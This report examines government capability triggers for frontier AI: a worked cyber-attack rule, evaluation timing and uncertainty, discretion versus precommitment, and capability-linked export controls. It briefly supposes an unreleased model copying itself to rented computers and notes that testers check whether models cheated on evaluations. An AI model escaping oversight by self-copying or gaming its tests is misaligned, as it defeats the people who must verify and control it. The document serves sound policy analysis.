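# Government actions on AI committed in advance to capability thresholds

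## The parts of a capability trigger

A capability trigger is a rule by which a government commits in advance to taking a specific action if tests show that an AI model has a specific ability. The ability might be finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, or automating AI research. The action might be an export restriction, an emergency review, a pause in development or a national mobilization. Ordinary regulation also imposes duties when certain conditions are met, but with a capability trigger the government decides its response before anyone knows when, or whether, a model will have the ability.

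Capability triggers address a timing problem that the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review prepared with help from more than 100 experts, calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data. With a trigger, legislators debate a costly measure in advance, but it takes effect only once there is evidence of the ability.

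### Terms and testing bodies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide variety of tasks) at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do. The developer, a government institute, or an outside body may run it. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the "if" part of the trigger is met. Evaluations can overestimate or underestimate a model's ability, so a test score may wrongly place a model above or below the threshold.

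Two government testing bodies matter most for what follows. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Older documents call it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the government renamed it in 2026. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

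That counterpart, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, and has tested more than 30 of them in about two years. The American center, at least, works through agreements that developers may decline. A trigger that relied on its tests would work only if developers kept agreeing to them or a new law required developers to hand over their models.

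### The five parts

A complete trigger specifies a condition, a measurement, who decides, an action and how the action ends. The rule is meant to settle all five in advance. If the drafters leave one out, officials will have to settle it during the emergency.

The condition in a capability trigger is the ability itself. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed criteria for choosing such an ability, which he calls a tripwire. There should be a plausible account of how the ability leads to harm. The harm should be very large, with a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The ability should be one that might emerge fairly soon, and its description should be concrete enough to guide the design of a test. The safeguards should also be difficult or expensive, because a developer can adopt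 quick and cheap ones as soon as the risk looks plausible, without an elaborate conditional promise. Karnofsky had developers' safeguards in mind, but the same reasoning holds for governments.

The measurement turns the ability into something a tester can observe. For weapons advice, the ideal experiment would test whether novices with access to a model could build the weapon more often than a control group without one, but nobody can run that experiment. Testers can instead run laboratory exercises with harmless stand-ins, which are slow and costly, or use sets of questions, which are quicker and cheaper. A model that does badly on the questions is probably far from the dangerous ability, but a good score is only weak evidence of the ability, because the questions are so much easier than the real task. Karnofsky therefore wants each condition paired with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant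 test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. Once a model does well on it, no practical test remains that could rule out the danger, and he thinks decision-makers should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability.

Drafters can also leave a buffer, a gap between the level at which the trigger fires and the level they judge dangerous. One reason for it is that tests are easier than the real task. Another is that models improve while a government prepares to act, so a slower procedure needs a wider buffer. The AI Security Institute found that the length of the tasks models complete alone in its narrow set of cyber tests has been doubling every few months, and that recent models have exceeded the earlier trend. If the doubling takes four months and a government needs *L* months to get from a test result to an action, the newest models will by then handle tasks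 about 2^(*L*/4) times as long, which is 1.2 times after one month and 2.8 times after six.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests a useful exercise for working out who decides. The reader imagines that an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers today, then asks who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. A trigger names the responsible person before the test and gives that person the authority to carry out the action.

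The end condition is the part most easily forgotten, because company promises hardly need one. A developer that promises not to release a model without certain safeguards may release it once they are ready. An export ban has no such built-in end, so its drafters have to specify a date or a test for ending it.

Cyber-attack ability is a convenient example because two of Karnofsky's six proposed tripwires concern it. One is a dramatic boost to the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state, and the other is dramatically faster discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws. The rule below, the "cyber trigger", is an invented example based on the second tripwire. Its numbers were chosen only to make the rule definite.

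| Part | The cyber trigger |
|---|---|
| Condition | A frontier model can find unknown flaws in widely used, fully updated software and turn them into working break-ins, with no human help after the first instruction. |
| Measurement | Before release, the national testing institute runs the model against ten sealed copies of real systems, with its safeguards off and five days for each system. The institute regards five break-ins as dangerous. The threshold is three, which leaves a buffer of two. |
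| Who decides | The institute's director certifies the score within 14 days. The responsible minister must act within seven days of the certificate. |
| Action | The minister bars general release of the model and export of its weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs in order to run it. Vetted defenders of critical software keep access so that they can repair flaws. |
| How it ends | The order lapses after 90 days unless the director certifies, on fresh tests, that users can still get past the safeguards or that thieves could readily take the weights. Each renewal lasts another 90 days. |

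In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A legislature that adopted a rule like the one in the example would therefore have to consider that an existing model might meet the condition on the day the law took effect.

### From company promises to government rules

Companies made such commitments before governments did. Initiatives to test models for dangerous abilities multiplied during 2023, and the first major discussion of thresholds with safeguards attached came late that year, around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November. By mid-2024, three leading developers had published frameworks. OpenAI graded abilities from "low" to "critical". It would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and would develop further only those at "high" or below. Anthropic modelled its "AI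 safety levels" on laboratory safety levels for dangerous pathogens, with stricter measures at each step. Google DeepMind's early framework defined critical levels of capability but let the company choose the safeguards case by case. Sixteen companies announced that they would have similar frameworks by early 2025, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated one during that year.

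Holden Karnofsky, who helped with the initial development of if-then commitments in 2023, explained them to outsiders in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer that the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, published in September 2024. By his definition, an if-then commitment requires a developer to have specific safeguards working once a model has a specific ability, and to delay deployment or development if necessary. He wrote that developers could adopt such commitments voluntarily and that regulators could potentially enforce them. He argued that people who expect a dangerous ability next year and people who never expect it can agree to the same commitment, because the sceptics believe it will require little beyond the testing. He also hoped that companies would try out a framework that lawmakers could later adopt.

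Under a capability trigger, the government itself acts, for instance by blocking exports or calling an emergency meeting. A regulator who enforces an if-then commitment instead makes the developer keep its safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues point to this gap. Developers' thresholds trigger only developers' measures, the thresholds differ from firm to firm, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Commercial pressure also works against developers' promises. Anthropic's 2026 policy, for example, makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. Most of the state's own role (verifying, compelling, receiving reports and acting) has yet to be written down.

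Their pilot suggests that governments could not improvise that share, since 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated would need preparation before the crisis. The evidence is thin, and they treat the results as tentative. They had planned to cover 65 capabilities, they assigned the ratings themselves, and each capability had at most two raters. Their method identifies what a government should have ready, but it doesn't set triggers for using it.

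### Other rules that resemble a capability trigger

Regulators have so far relied mostly on compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known examples. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations of a computer. The US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), compute thresholds let officials begin their scrutiny before a model's release and spare developers of smaller models the burden. But computation is an increasingly poor stand-in for ability. Bengio and colleagues note that gains come increasingly from techniques that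 developers apply after a model's initial training. Two models on the same side of a compute threshold could therefore score zero and six in the cyber trigger's ten break-in tests. Compute thresholds may be most useful for deciding which models the institute should test.

Other rules apply only after something has gone wrong. The thresholds in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, include death or serious injury to more than 50 people and more than $1 billion in property damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined how such criteria would handle ten real and constructed incidents, and found that both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require harm before a duty to report begins. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. If the cyber trigger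 worked this way, it would not take effect until an attack had, say, shut down a hospital.

Gomez and colleagues favour some triggers that fire before harm occurs, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, there is little time to intervene, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must report regardless of the number of cases. Such a rule comes close to a capability trigger, but it requires an event in the world, such as a model helping someone with a weapon, whereas a capability trigger can fire on a test result alone.

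A forecast gives a date or a probability but doesn't commit anyone to act. Forecast dates for advanced AI are also unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, cites a large expert survey on when machines will outperform people at every task. The median date moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in a single year. A government that had tied its plans to the earlier survey would have had to redo them, but the wording of the cyber trigger would not have changed.

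Red lines are boundaries that states or scientists declare AI must not cross. They can cover the same abilities as a capability trigger, but many don't include a response. For example, "No model may break into computer systems unaided" sets a limit for developers but doesn't specify what the government will do if a model crosses it.

Sarma and colleagues also ask which facts should set off which policies. They distinguish the demonstration of an ability, its deployment in working use, and the transformation of society that may follow, because these may come years apart. They argue that security policy should respond mainly to demonstration. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen "is concerning when it exists, not when it is commercially available." Officials therefore need access to models before release. Policies on jobs and education can wait for measurable economic effects such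 as displaced workers or falling wages, though a government has to build the retraining schemes and insurance funds years ahead. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts. They assign no separate policies to deployment but treat it as context, since real-world obstacles help determine whether a new ability favours attackers over defenders. On this division, the cyber trigger is correctly tied to a demonstrated ability, while unemployment aid should depend on measured economic effects rather than on a model passing a programming test.

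### How automatic a trigger is

Finally, triggers differ in how much an official can still decide after the model is scored. The strictest triggers are self-executing. For example, a statute could forbid the release of any model that breaks into three of the ten systems, and the ban would bind the developer as soon as the score existed. Even a rule like this is less strict if it allows a waiver, which is a legal power to suspend an action that would otherwise follow automatically.

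The cyber trigger in the table requires an official finding. It takes effect only when the director certifies the score, and the minister must then act. In the loosest version, the minister would only have to consider acting, perhaps by convening a review within seven days, and could close the review without issuing an order. Sarma and colleagues, who are wary of automatic responses, recommend triggers of about this strength. They say officials should revisit any plan that assumed slower progress if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research.

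Some arrangements measure a capability but have no public threshold and no action attached. The US government, for example, prepared voluntary tests of models' hacking ability after a presidential order of June 2026. When Rozen (2026) reported on the tests in August, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, the White House had not explained which metrics it would use or how it would report the results.

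A trigger's strictness is a poor guide to the severity of the action that follows. A single case of smallpox automatically requires a country to notify the World Health Organization, which is a mild step, whereas a trigger that only requires a president to consider acting could lead to a national mobilization.

Where a rule requires an official finding, whoever signs the finding holds the remaining discretion. A president who dislikes the action can no longer refuse it, but can pressure the tester. Two former officials told the Associated Press for the ABC News story that the White House recently asked staff at the American testing center to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the center's findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others expect the closer tie to bring it prominence and money. If the center's director had to certify three break-ins out of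 ten, the director's independence would matter as much as the wording of the law.

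## Deciding in advance or keeping discretion

A government without a capability trigger can still act against a dangerous model. Its officials weigh the evidence when it arrives and choose a response, as they do in most emergencies. A government that adopts a trigger gives up some of that freedom, so supporters of triggers have to show what it gains in return. They argue that deciding in advance saves time, that people with different expectations about AI can agree on the decision, and that agencies and companies can prepare for it.

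### Response time

Response time runs from the day a model first has a dangerous ability to the day the government's action takes effect. It is a sum of five stages:

response time = detection + verification + deliberation + legal authority + implementation

Before a government can respond to a new AI capability, someone has to notice signs of it and testers have to confirm it. Officials then decide whether and how to act. They also need legal authority, which may mean waiting for a new statute. Then they have to issue orders and get companies to comply. A trigger set in advance shortens only the decision and the wait for legal authority, because legislators have already debated the response and granted the power.

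Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stages take 30, 30, 60, 90 and 30 days. An unprepared government would act after 240 days. A trigger that removed deliberation and the wait for legal authority would cut this to 90 days. The cyber trigger would come close to 90 days, since the minister has at most seven days to act on the director's certificate.

How much models improve in those 150 days depends on their rate of progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes about half the time. As in the buffer calculation, a horizon that doubles every *D* days grows 2^(*T*/*D*)-fold over a response time of *T* days. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*,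 gives much shorter doubling times for recent models.

| Doubling time | Growth in 240 days (no trigger) | Growth in 90 days (trigger) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months (2019 to 2025) | 2.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 3.6-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 6.5-fold | 2.0-fold |

Faster progress makes the time saved by a trigger more valuable, but it also means that capabilities grow more before a government with a trigger acts. At the 89-day rate, that growth is nearly as large as what an unprepared government would have faced at the seven-month rate.

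The 89-day figure rests on a few models and depends on the choice of tasks. With its older set of tasks, METR got 109 days for the same period. The trend did hold up in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger (ErnestScribbler, 2026). Allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task changed the doubling times by less than 10%.

A model's ability doesn't rise in proportion to its horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rises by about the same amount with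 each doubling of task length, so the table is a fair guide to the pace at today's longer horizons. The table doesn't measure danger, however, and a model with twice the horizon can't necessarily do twice the damage.

### Agreement and preparation

Karnofsky argues that optimists and sceptics can sign the same conditional promise. This matters more if they are unlikely to settle their differences first, and forecasters do not seem close to settling them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all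 now thought it likely in 2027. If legislators wait for a stable forecast before drafting a rule, the ability could arrive first.

But a conditional rule settles only disagreements about when a capability will arrive. A legislator who thinks automated discovery of software flaws will mostly help defenders has no reason to accept an export ban triggered by that capability, whenever it arrives. And a legislator who votes for a rule because they expect its threshold never to be reached may well want to repeal it if the threshold is reached, an example of what economists call time inconsistency.

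Anthropic's experience suggests that thresholds do not create agreement by themselves. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, other developers and governments would be persuaded to act. Its account of the third version of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) said this had happened only to a limited extent. US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and government engagement was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds." The same experience points to a risk in waiting, since a government that keeps its discretion may not use it when the evidence comes in.

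There is better evidence that a known rule leads people to prepare, though it comes from a company. Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards for models that could help people of modest skill and resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it built increasingly accurate filters for dangerous questions and answers to meet that standard, and it turned on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own policy, but the filters exist. A government rule could similarly lead agencies to draft orders, hire testers and rehearse the procedure. Companies would know which safeguards would prevent or end the government's action.

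People can prepare for a rule only if it is spelled out and they believe it will be applied. Anthropic defined its early safety levels in detail but left the later ones largely blank, because it could not say what safeguards a model several generations away would need. It has since replaced some firm commitments with non-binding public goals, partly because it could not meet the hardest requirements alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, judged this better on balance than keeping commitments the company would not follow, but raised the concern that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own. Government agencies would respond to a doubtful promise much as companies would, and an agency head who expects ministers to back down will spend the budget on something else.

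### Whether anyone will see the crossing

A trigger removes the need for forecasts, but someone still has to detect that the model has crossed the threshold. In the worked example, detection and verification take 60 of the 90 days that remain once the trigger is in place. If nobody runs the test, or if the result is unclear, the 90 days could become a year, and the trigger would have saved no time.

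Where a suitable test exists, 30 days for verification is a reasonable guess. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. These should take a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the testing software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated. Detecting that a model has crossed a threshold is less certain. METR covers only public models and skips some of those for lack of staff. At one point in 2026 it had no estimate for three prominent releases, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A government that relied on such a volunteer effort could miss a model that crossed its threshold.

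The tests are also running out of hard tasks, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March her forecast already looked much too low to her, because METR had put a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A government whose threshold was a 24-hour horizon could not have told whether the model was far below it or well past it. The two ends of the interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is about 320 days of progress at the 89-day rate. That is more than twice the time that the trigger saves in the example.

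Better statistics would narrow that interval but would not remove every error. ErnestScribbler calculates that if the human times behind the tasks were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. At the same 89-day rate, this would date the crossing about 107 days too early or too late. Such an error matters little for estimates of how fast models improve, because it affects all models alike, but it matters much more for a rule that depends on one model's exact level. The problem is not going away. In the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that speed up AI research "are getting harder to measure."

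Biological risk is even harder to assess. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to show that the risk is low, but it cannot show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. When verification takes longer than the time between model releases, officials are judging a model that its developer has already replaced.

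Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards despite the doubt. A legislature could write the same default into a trigger, so that the government acts unless tests rule out the capability. The rule would then work even with poor tests, but it would cause more false alarms.

Automated AI research, the other ability that people most often propose as a condition, may take even longer to verify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses METR's investigation inside Anthropic. METR's staff had access to internal data on training and to the employees concerned. They estimated that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to three times. The public version omits some of the findings that most shaped their conclusions. Cotra, comparing the report with Anthropic's policy, thought that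 the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Even with unusually good access, which Anthropic had granted voluntarily, METR needed several months to reach a judgement that most outsiders cannot check.

The argument that committing in advance saves time is therefore strongest for abilities that testers can demonstrate within weeks, such as breaking into sealed computers. For weapons advice or automated research, a legislature would save more time by improving the tests than by deciding its response in advance.

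### Radical optionality

The most developed alternative also starts from uncertainty but leaves the decision open. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulation for now while they build the capacity to regulate well later. They assume that AI could bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology with AI's military uses will need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build, so a government that starts once the danger is plain will be too late.

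Winter and Bullock use the word "radical" because they would have governments spend almost unlimited money and political effort on being ready. They argue that the stakes would justify a measure even if it had a 95% chance of being wasted. They are much more careful about harming innovation, and choose measures that place little burden on developers. An abandoned American reporting rule, for example, would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department one email every few months. They also propose legal protection for employees who report dangers, independent audits, a better-funded testing center, stronger security for model weights and a reserve of private experts whom the government could call up in an emergency.

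People who oppose deciding more now argue mainly that governments have been bad at predicting technology. Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind one of the best reasoning models. Rules are also hard to change once a legislature adopts them.

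This is a strong objection to writing a fixed stand-in for capability, such as cost or computation, into a statute. It is weaker against a capability trigger, because a cheap model that can break into computers would still meet the condition. But capability tests also go out of date, as METR's have. A drafter could follow Winter and Bullock's own advice on definitions by fixing the ability and the action in the statute and letting an agency update the test.

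The two approaches overlap. Winter and Bullock recommend if-then commitments as one way to keep rules flexible, but they deliberately don't recommend any large expansion of emergency powers. They point to the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet they admit that a government might need such powers in a real emergency. A narrow trigger is one possible answer. It grants a single named power for a limited time after a specified test result, which leaves less room for abuse than a general emergency power.

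The stages of response time make it easier to see what each approach contributes. Reporting duties and protected whistleblowers speed up detection, skilled testers speed up verification, and trained staff speed up implementation. Suppose that good preparation halves each of these. Suppose too that the legislature has given officials a standing power to act if they see fit, a step that goes further than most of what Winter and Bullock propose. In days:

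| Stage | Unprepared | Trigger only | Capacity and standing power | Capacity and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Verification | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Deliberation | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Legal authority | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Implementation | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 240 | 90 | 105 | 45 |
| Growth in horizon at the 89-day rate | 6.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.4-fold |

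On these numbers, a well-prepared government with full discretion is only 15 days slower than an unprepared one with a trigger. Of the 150 days that the trigger saves, 60 come from the promise to act, which removes the deliberation. The other 90 come from having the legal power ready, which a government can do without promising to use it.

Sixty days, however, is the least certain number in the table, because officials sometimes act quickly under existing powers, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026, but can also argue indefinitely. In a shorter essay on the same proposal, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, concedes that he cannot promise everyone will agree on when AI is advanced enough to make regulating it a national security imperative. Radical optionality has no procedure for settling that disagreement, whereas a trigger requires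 legislators to settle it beforehand, one ability at a time.

### Speed against false alarms

Deliberation is not just delay, because officials who take 60 days may discover that the alarm was false. Whether a government should give up that chance depends on what speed is worth and what mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that the dangerous ability is really there when the trigger fires, *B* the expected harm that the government avoids by acting sooner, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Officials with discretion would be fooled by some false alarms too, so let *s* be the share that they would catch. Assuming that they would take the same action in the end if the danger were real, the trigger does better when

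*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *s* × *C*

In an example for the cyber trigger, again with invented numbers, half of all firings are genuine and officials would catch 80% of the false ones. Each day of delay costs $100 million in expected damage, so saving 150 days is worth $15 billion. Barring one model from general release for 90 days costs $3 billion. The left side is then 0.5 × 15, or $7.5 billion, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.8 × 3, or $1.2 billion. The trigger is clearly better here, and would be better as long as more than about 14% of firings were genuine.

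If the same test instead triggers a national pause in frontier development that costs $60 billion, the right side rises to $24 billion and discretion is the better choice. Committing in advance would be better only if more than 76% of firings were genuine. A pause might prevent more harm than a bar on a single model, but if half of firings are genuine, acting sooner would have to avert more than $48 billion in harm to justify making the pause automatic.

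The result also depends on what the trigger is compared with. If the government already has a standing power to act, the trigger saves 60 days instead of 150, and *B* falls to $6 billion. The 90-day bar still passes, with a benefit of $3 billion against a cost of $1.2 billion, but at least 29% of firings now have to be genuine.

Two design choices for a trigger change these calculations. A wide buffer lowers *p* because the trigger will fire more often on models that are not yet dangerous. A short, reversible action lowers *C*. So a legislature that wants an early trigger should attach a mild action to it, such as a compulsory review, and keep stronger actions for clearer evidence or for a decision by officials.

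Treating each day of delay as equally harmful probably understates the value of speed, because models become more capable during the delay, which likely makes the later days more dangerous. The value of discretion depends on how well officials use it. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the fear that regulators with new tools will see reasons to use them everywhere. If that fear is justified, officials would catch fewer than 80% of the false alarms, and discretion would lose some of its advantage. No government has fired enough capability triggers to measure *p*, so anyone who uses the inequality has to guess its value.

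### From test results to government action

In an online exchange in 2026, after Anthropic revised its policy, Oliver Habryka questioned whether a government could connect a test to an action at all. Habryka, who runs a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, argued that advocates had spent years on evaluations and if-then commitments but had achieved little in law. He had not heard a single proposal for a government version that looked workable. From his conversations with people in policy, he concluded that nobody had worked out even how to begin connecting capability evaluations to policymaking. He thought advocates should have pressed for measures that slow AI development directly, such as liability for harm, taxes on AI chips or moratoriums on data centers. In his view, the EU's AI Act was closer to these measures because it imposes duties on every frontier developer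 as soon as it applies.

Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, agreed that political support had fallen well short of his hopes and that some of the original aims of company frameworks now looked untenable. But he saw even less support for deliberately slowing AI. He replied that California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, have significant elements that resemble if-then policies, whereas attempts to legislate a slowdown had made no progress.

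Winter and Bullock say SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety protocol much like the ones they already wrote voluntarily. The Code calls for more detail, including a report on how each model complies with the developer's framework, and some of these documents go to the European AI Office, the EU's regulator. Karnofsky is right that lawmakers have taken up the company frameworks. But the duties Winter and Bullock describe fall on developers rather than governments, so Habryka's criticism holds for capability triggers.

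On paper, a certificate and a deadline are enough to connect a capability threshold to a government action, as in the cyber trigger, so the argument is less convincing as a claim that nobody knows how to do this. Reliable tests and willing legislators are harder to find. A legislature could start with the existing reports and require the regulator to open a review within seven days whenever a developer reports that a model has reached one of the developer's own thresholds. Such a review would do little harm if the alarm proved false.

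## Export restrictions tied to capability

An export restriction is much stronger than a compulsory review, which is one of the mildest actions a trigger could set off. The United States has already issued two export restrictions aimed at AI models: a general rule in January 2025, whose threshold adjusted automatically, and an order to a single company in June 2026, which had no published threshold.

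### What an export control can reach

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive goods and technologies and can require a licence to export them. The exporter, which for an AI model is usually the developer or a cloud company, applies to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides whether to grant the licence. A company may also need a licence to release controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, because the law treats this as a "deemed export".

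Export controls on AI can cover chips, model weights or remote access to models. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and restricting them limits what foreign developers can train later. Restricting weights has a more immediate effect, since anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it without the developer's permission. Remote access lets customers use a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers.

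Remote access is the easiest of these to withdraw. A developer can end it within hours, although users keep whatever the model has already given them, including any software flaws it has found. Chips that have reached another country generally stay there. Stolen weights cannot be recalled, because thieves can copy them and send them anywhere at once, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) points out. Openly published weights cannot be recalled either. A trigger that restricts weights therefore has to take effect before the first copy leaves the developer's control, which is another reason for a buffer.

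### The Diffusion Rule's moving threshold

BIS issued the framework usually called the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It covered chips and model weights but placed no new limits on remote access.

BIS set its limits on chips by date. Each approved data-center operator from outside a group of close partners could install a limited amount of computing power in a given country, and that limit rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. BIS chose the limits to keep these data centers about 12 months behind what the most advanced models would need, so it had to forecast nearly three years of growth in AI training.

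The control on weights, which needed no such forecast, covered closed models, whose weights developers keep private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), no model had reached that level when the rule came out. A developer needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would normally refuse one unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany. Covington (2025), another law firm, describes an exemption that let companies based in those places store the weights in any country not under an American arms embargo, if the site met security requirements. Their permanent foreign employees could also work with the weights without a deemed-export licence.

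Two exclusions made the threshold for weights move. BIS did not control open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also did not control a closed model that was less powerful than the most powerful open one, even if the closed model was above 10^26 operations. "Less powerful" here meant trained with fewer operations. If *O* is the number of operations behind the largest open model, the threshold for closed models is

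threshold = max(10^26, *O*)

The table follows one closed model as developers release larger and larger open ones. All the models are invented.

| Event | Largest open model (operations) | Threshold for closed models | Closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule takes effect | 0.5 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | Needs a licence |
| A developer publishes a larger open model | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Needs a licence |
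| Another developer publishes a larger one still | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Free to export |

The threshold could rise without an amendment to the regulation, but it could never fall, because a published model cannot be unpublished. *The Parting Blow*, an account by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that a developer could classify its own model, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the American testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute. A developer who was unsure could ask BIS for a ruling.

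Under the Diffusion Rule, the export restriction on a closed model was to expire when an open model overtook it, because withholding a closed model achieves little once foreign users can download a better one. This also solved the problem of how to end an export ban. The rule had all five parts of a complete trigger, but its condition was an amount of computation instead of a demonstrated ability.

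That substitution weakened the moving threshold in particular. An open model that matched the best closed ones with unusually little training compute, as DeepSeek's reasoning model nearly did, would not have moved the threshold, so BIS would have kept restricting closed models that were no better. An open model trained inefficiently would have raised the threshold too far, freeing far more capable closed models from the restrictions.

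A drafter could keep the mechanism but replace the computation with a test score. In the cyber trigger, the export bar might apply only to a model that achieves at least three break-ins and beats the best open model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. With that lag, the bar on a leading model's weights would last about four months, a little longer than the 90-day order in the example. But Epoch measures general ability, and the lag in hacking may differ. The AI Security Institute has found closed models consistently ahead on its cyber tests.

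A moving threshold measures how much danger one more export would add, which can be small even when the total danger is large. Suppose an open model succeeds in six out of ten break-ins. The export restriction would then lift for every closed model that scores six or less, just when anyone with enough chips had gained the same ability. A government would need a different action to respond to that spread, such as an emergency programme to repair software.

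On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive", announced that it would not enforce the rule, and promised a replacement. BIS sent a follow-up rule for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

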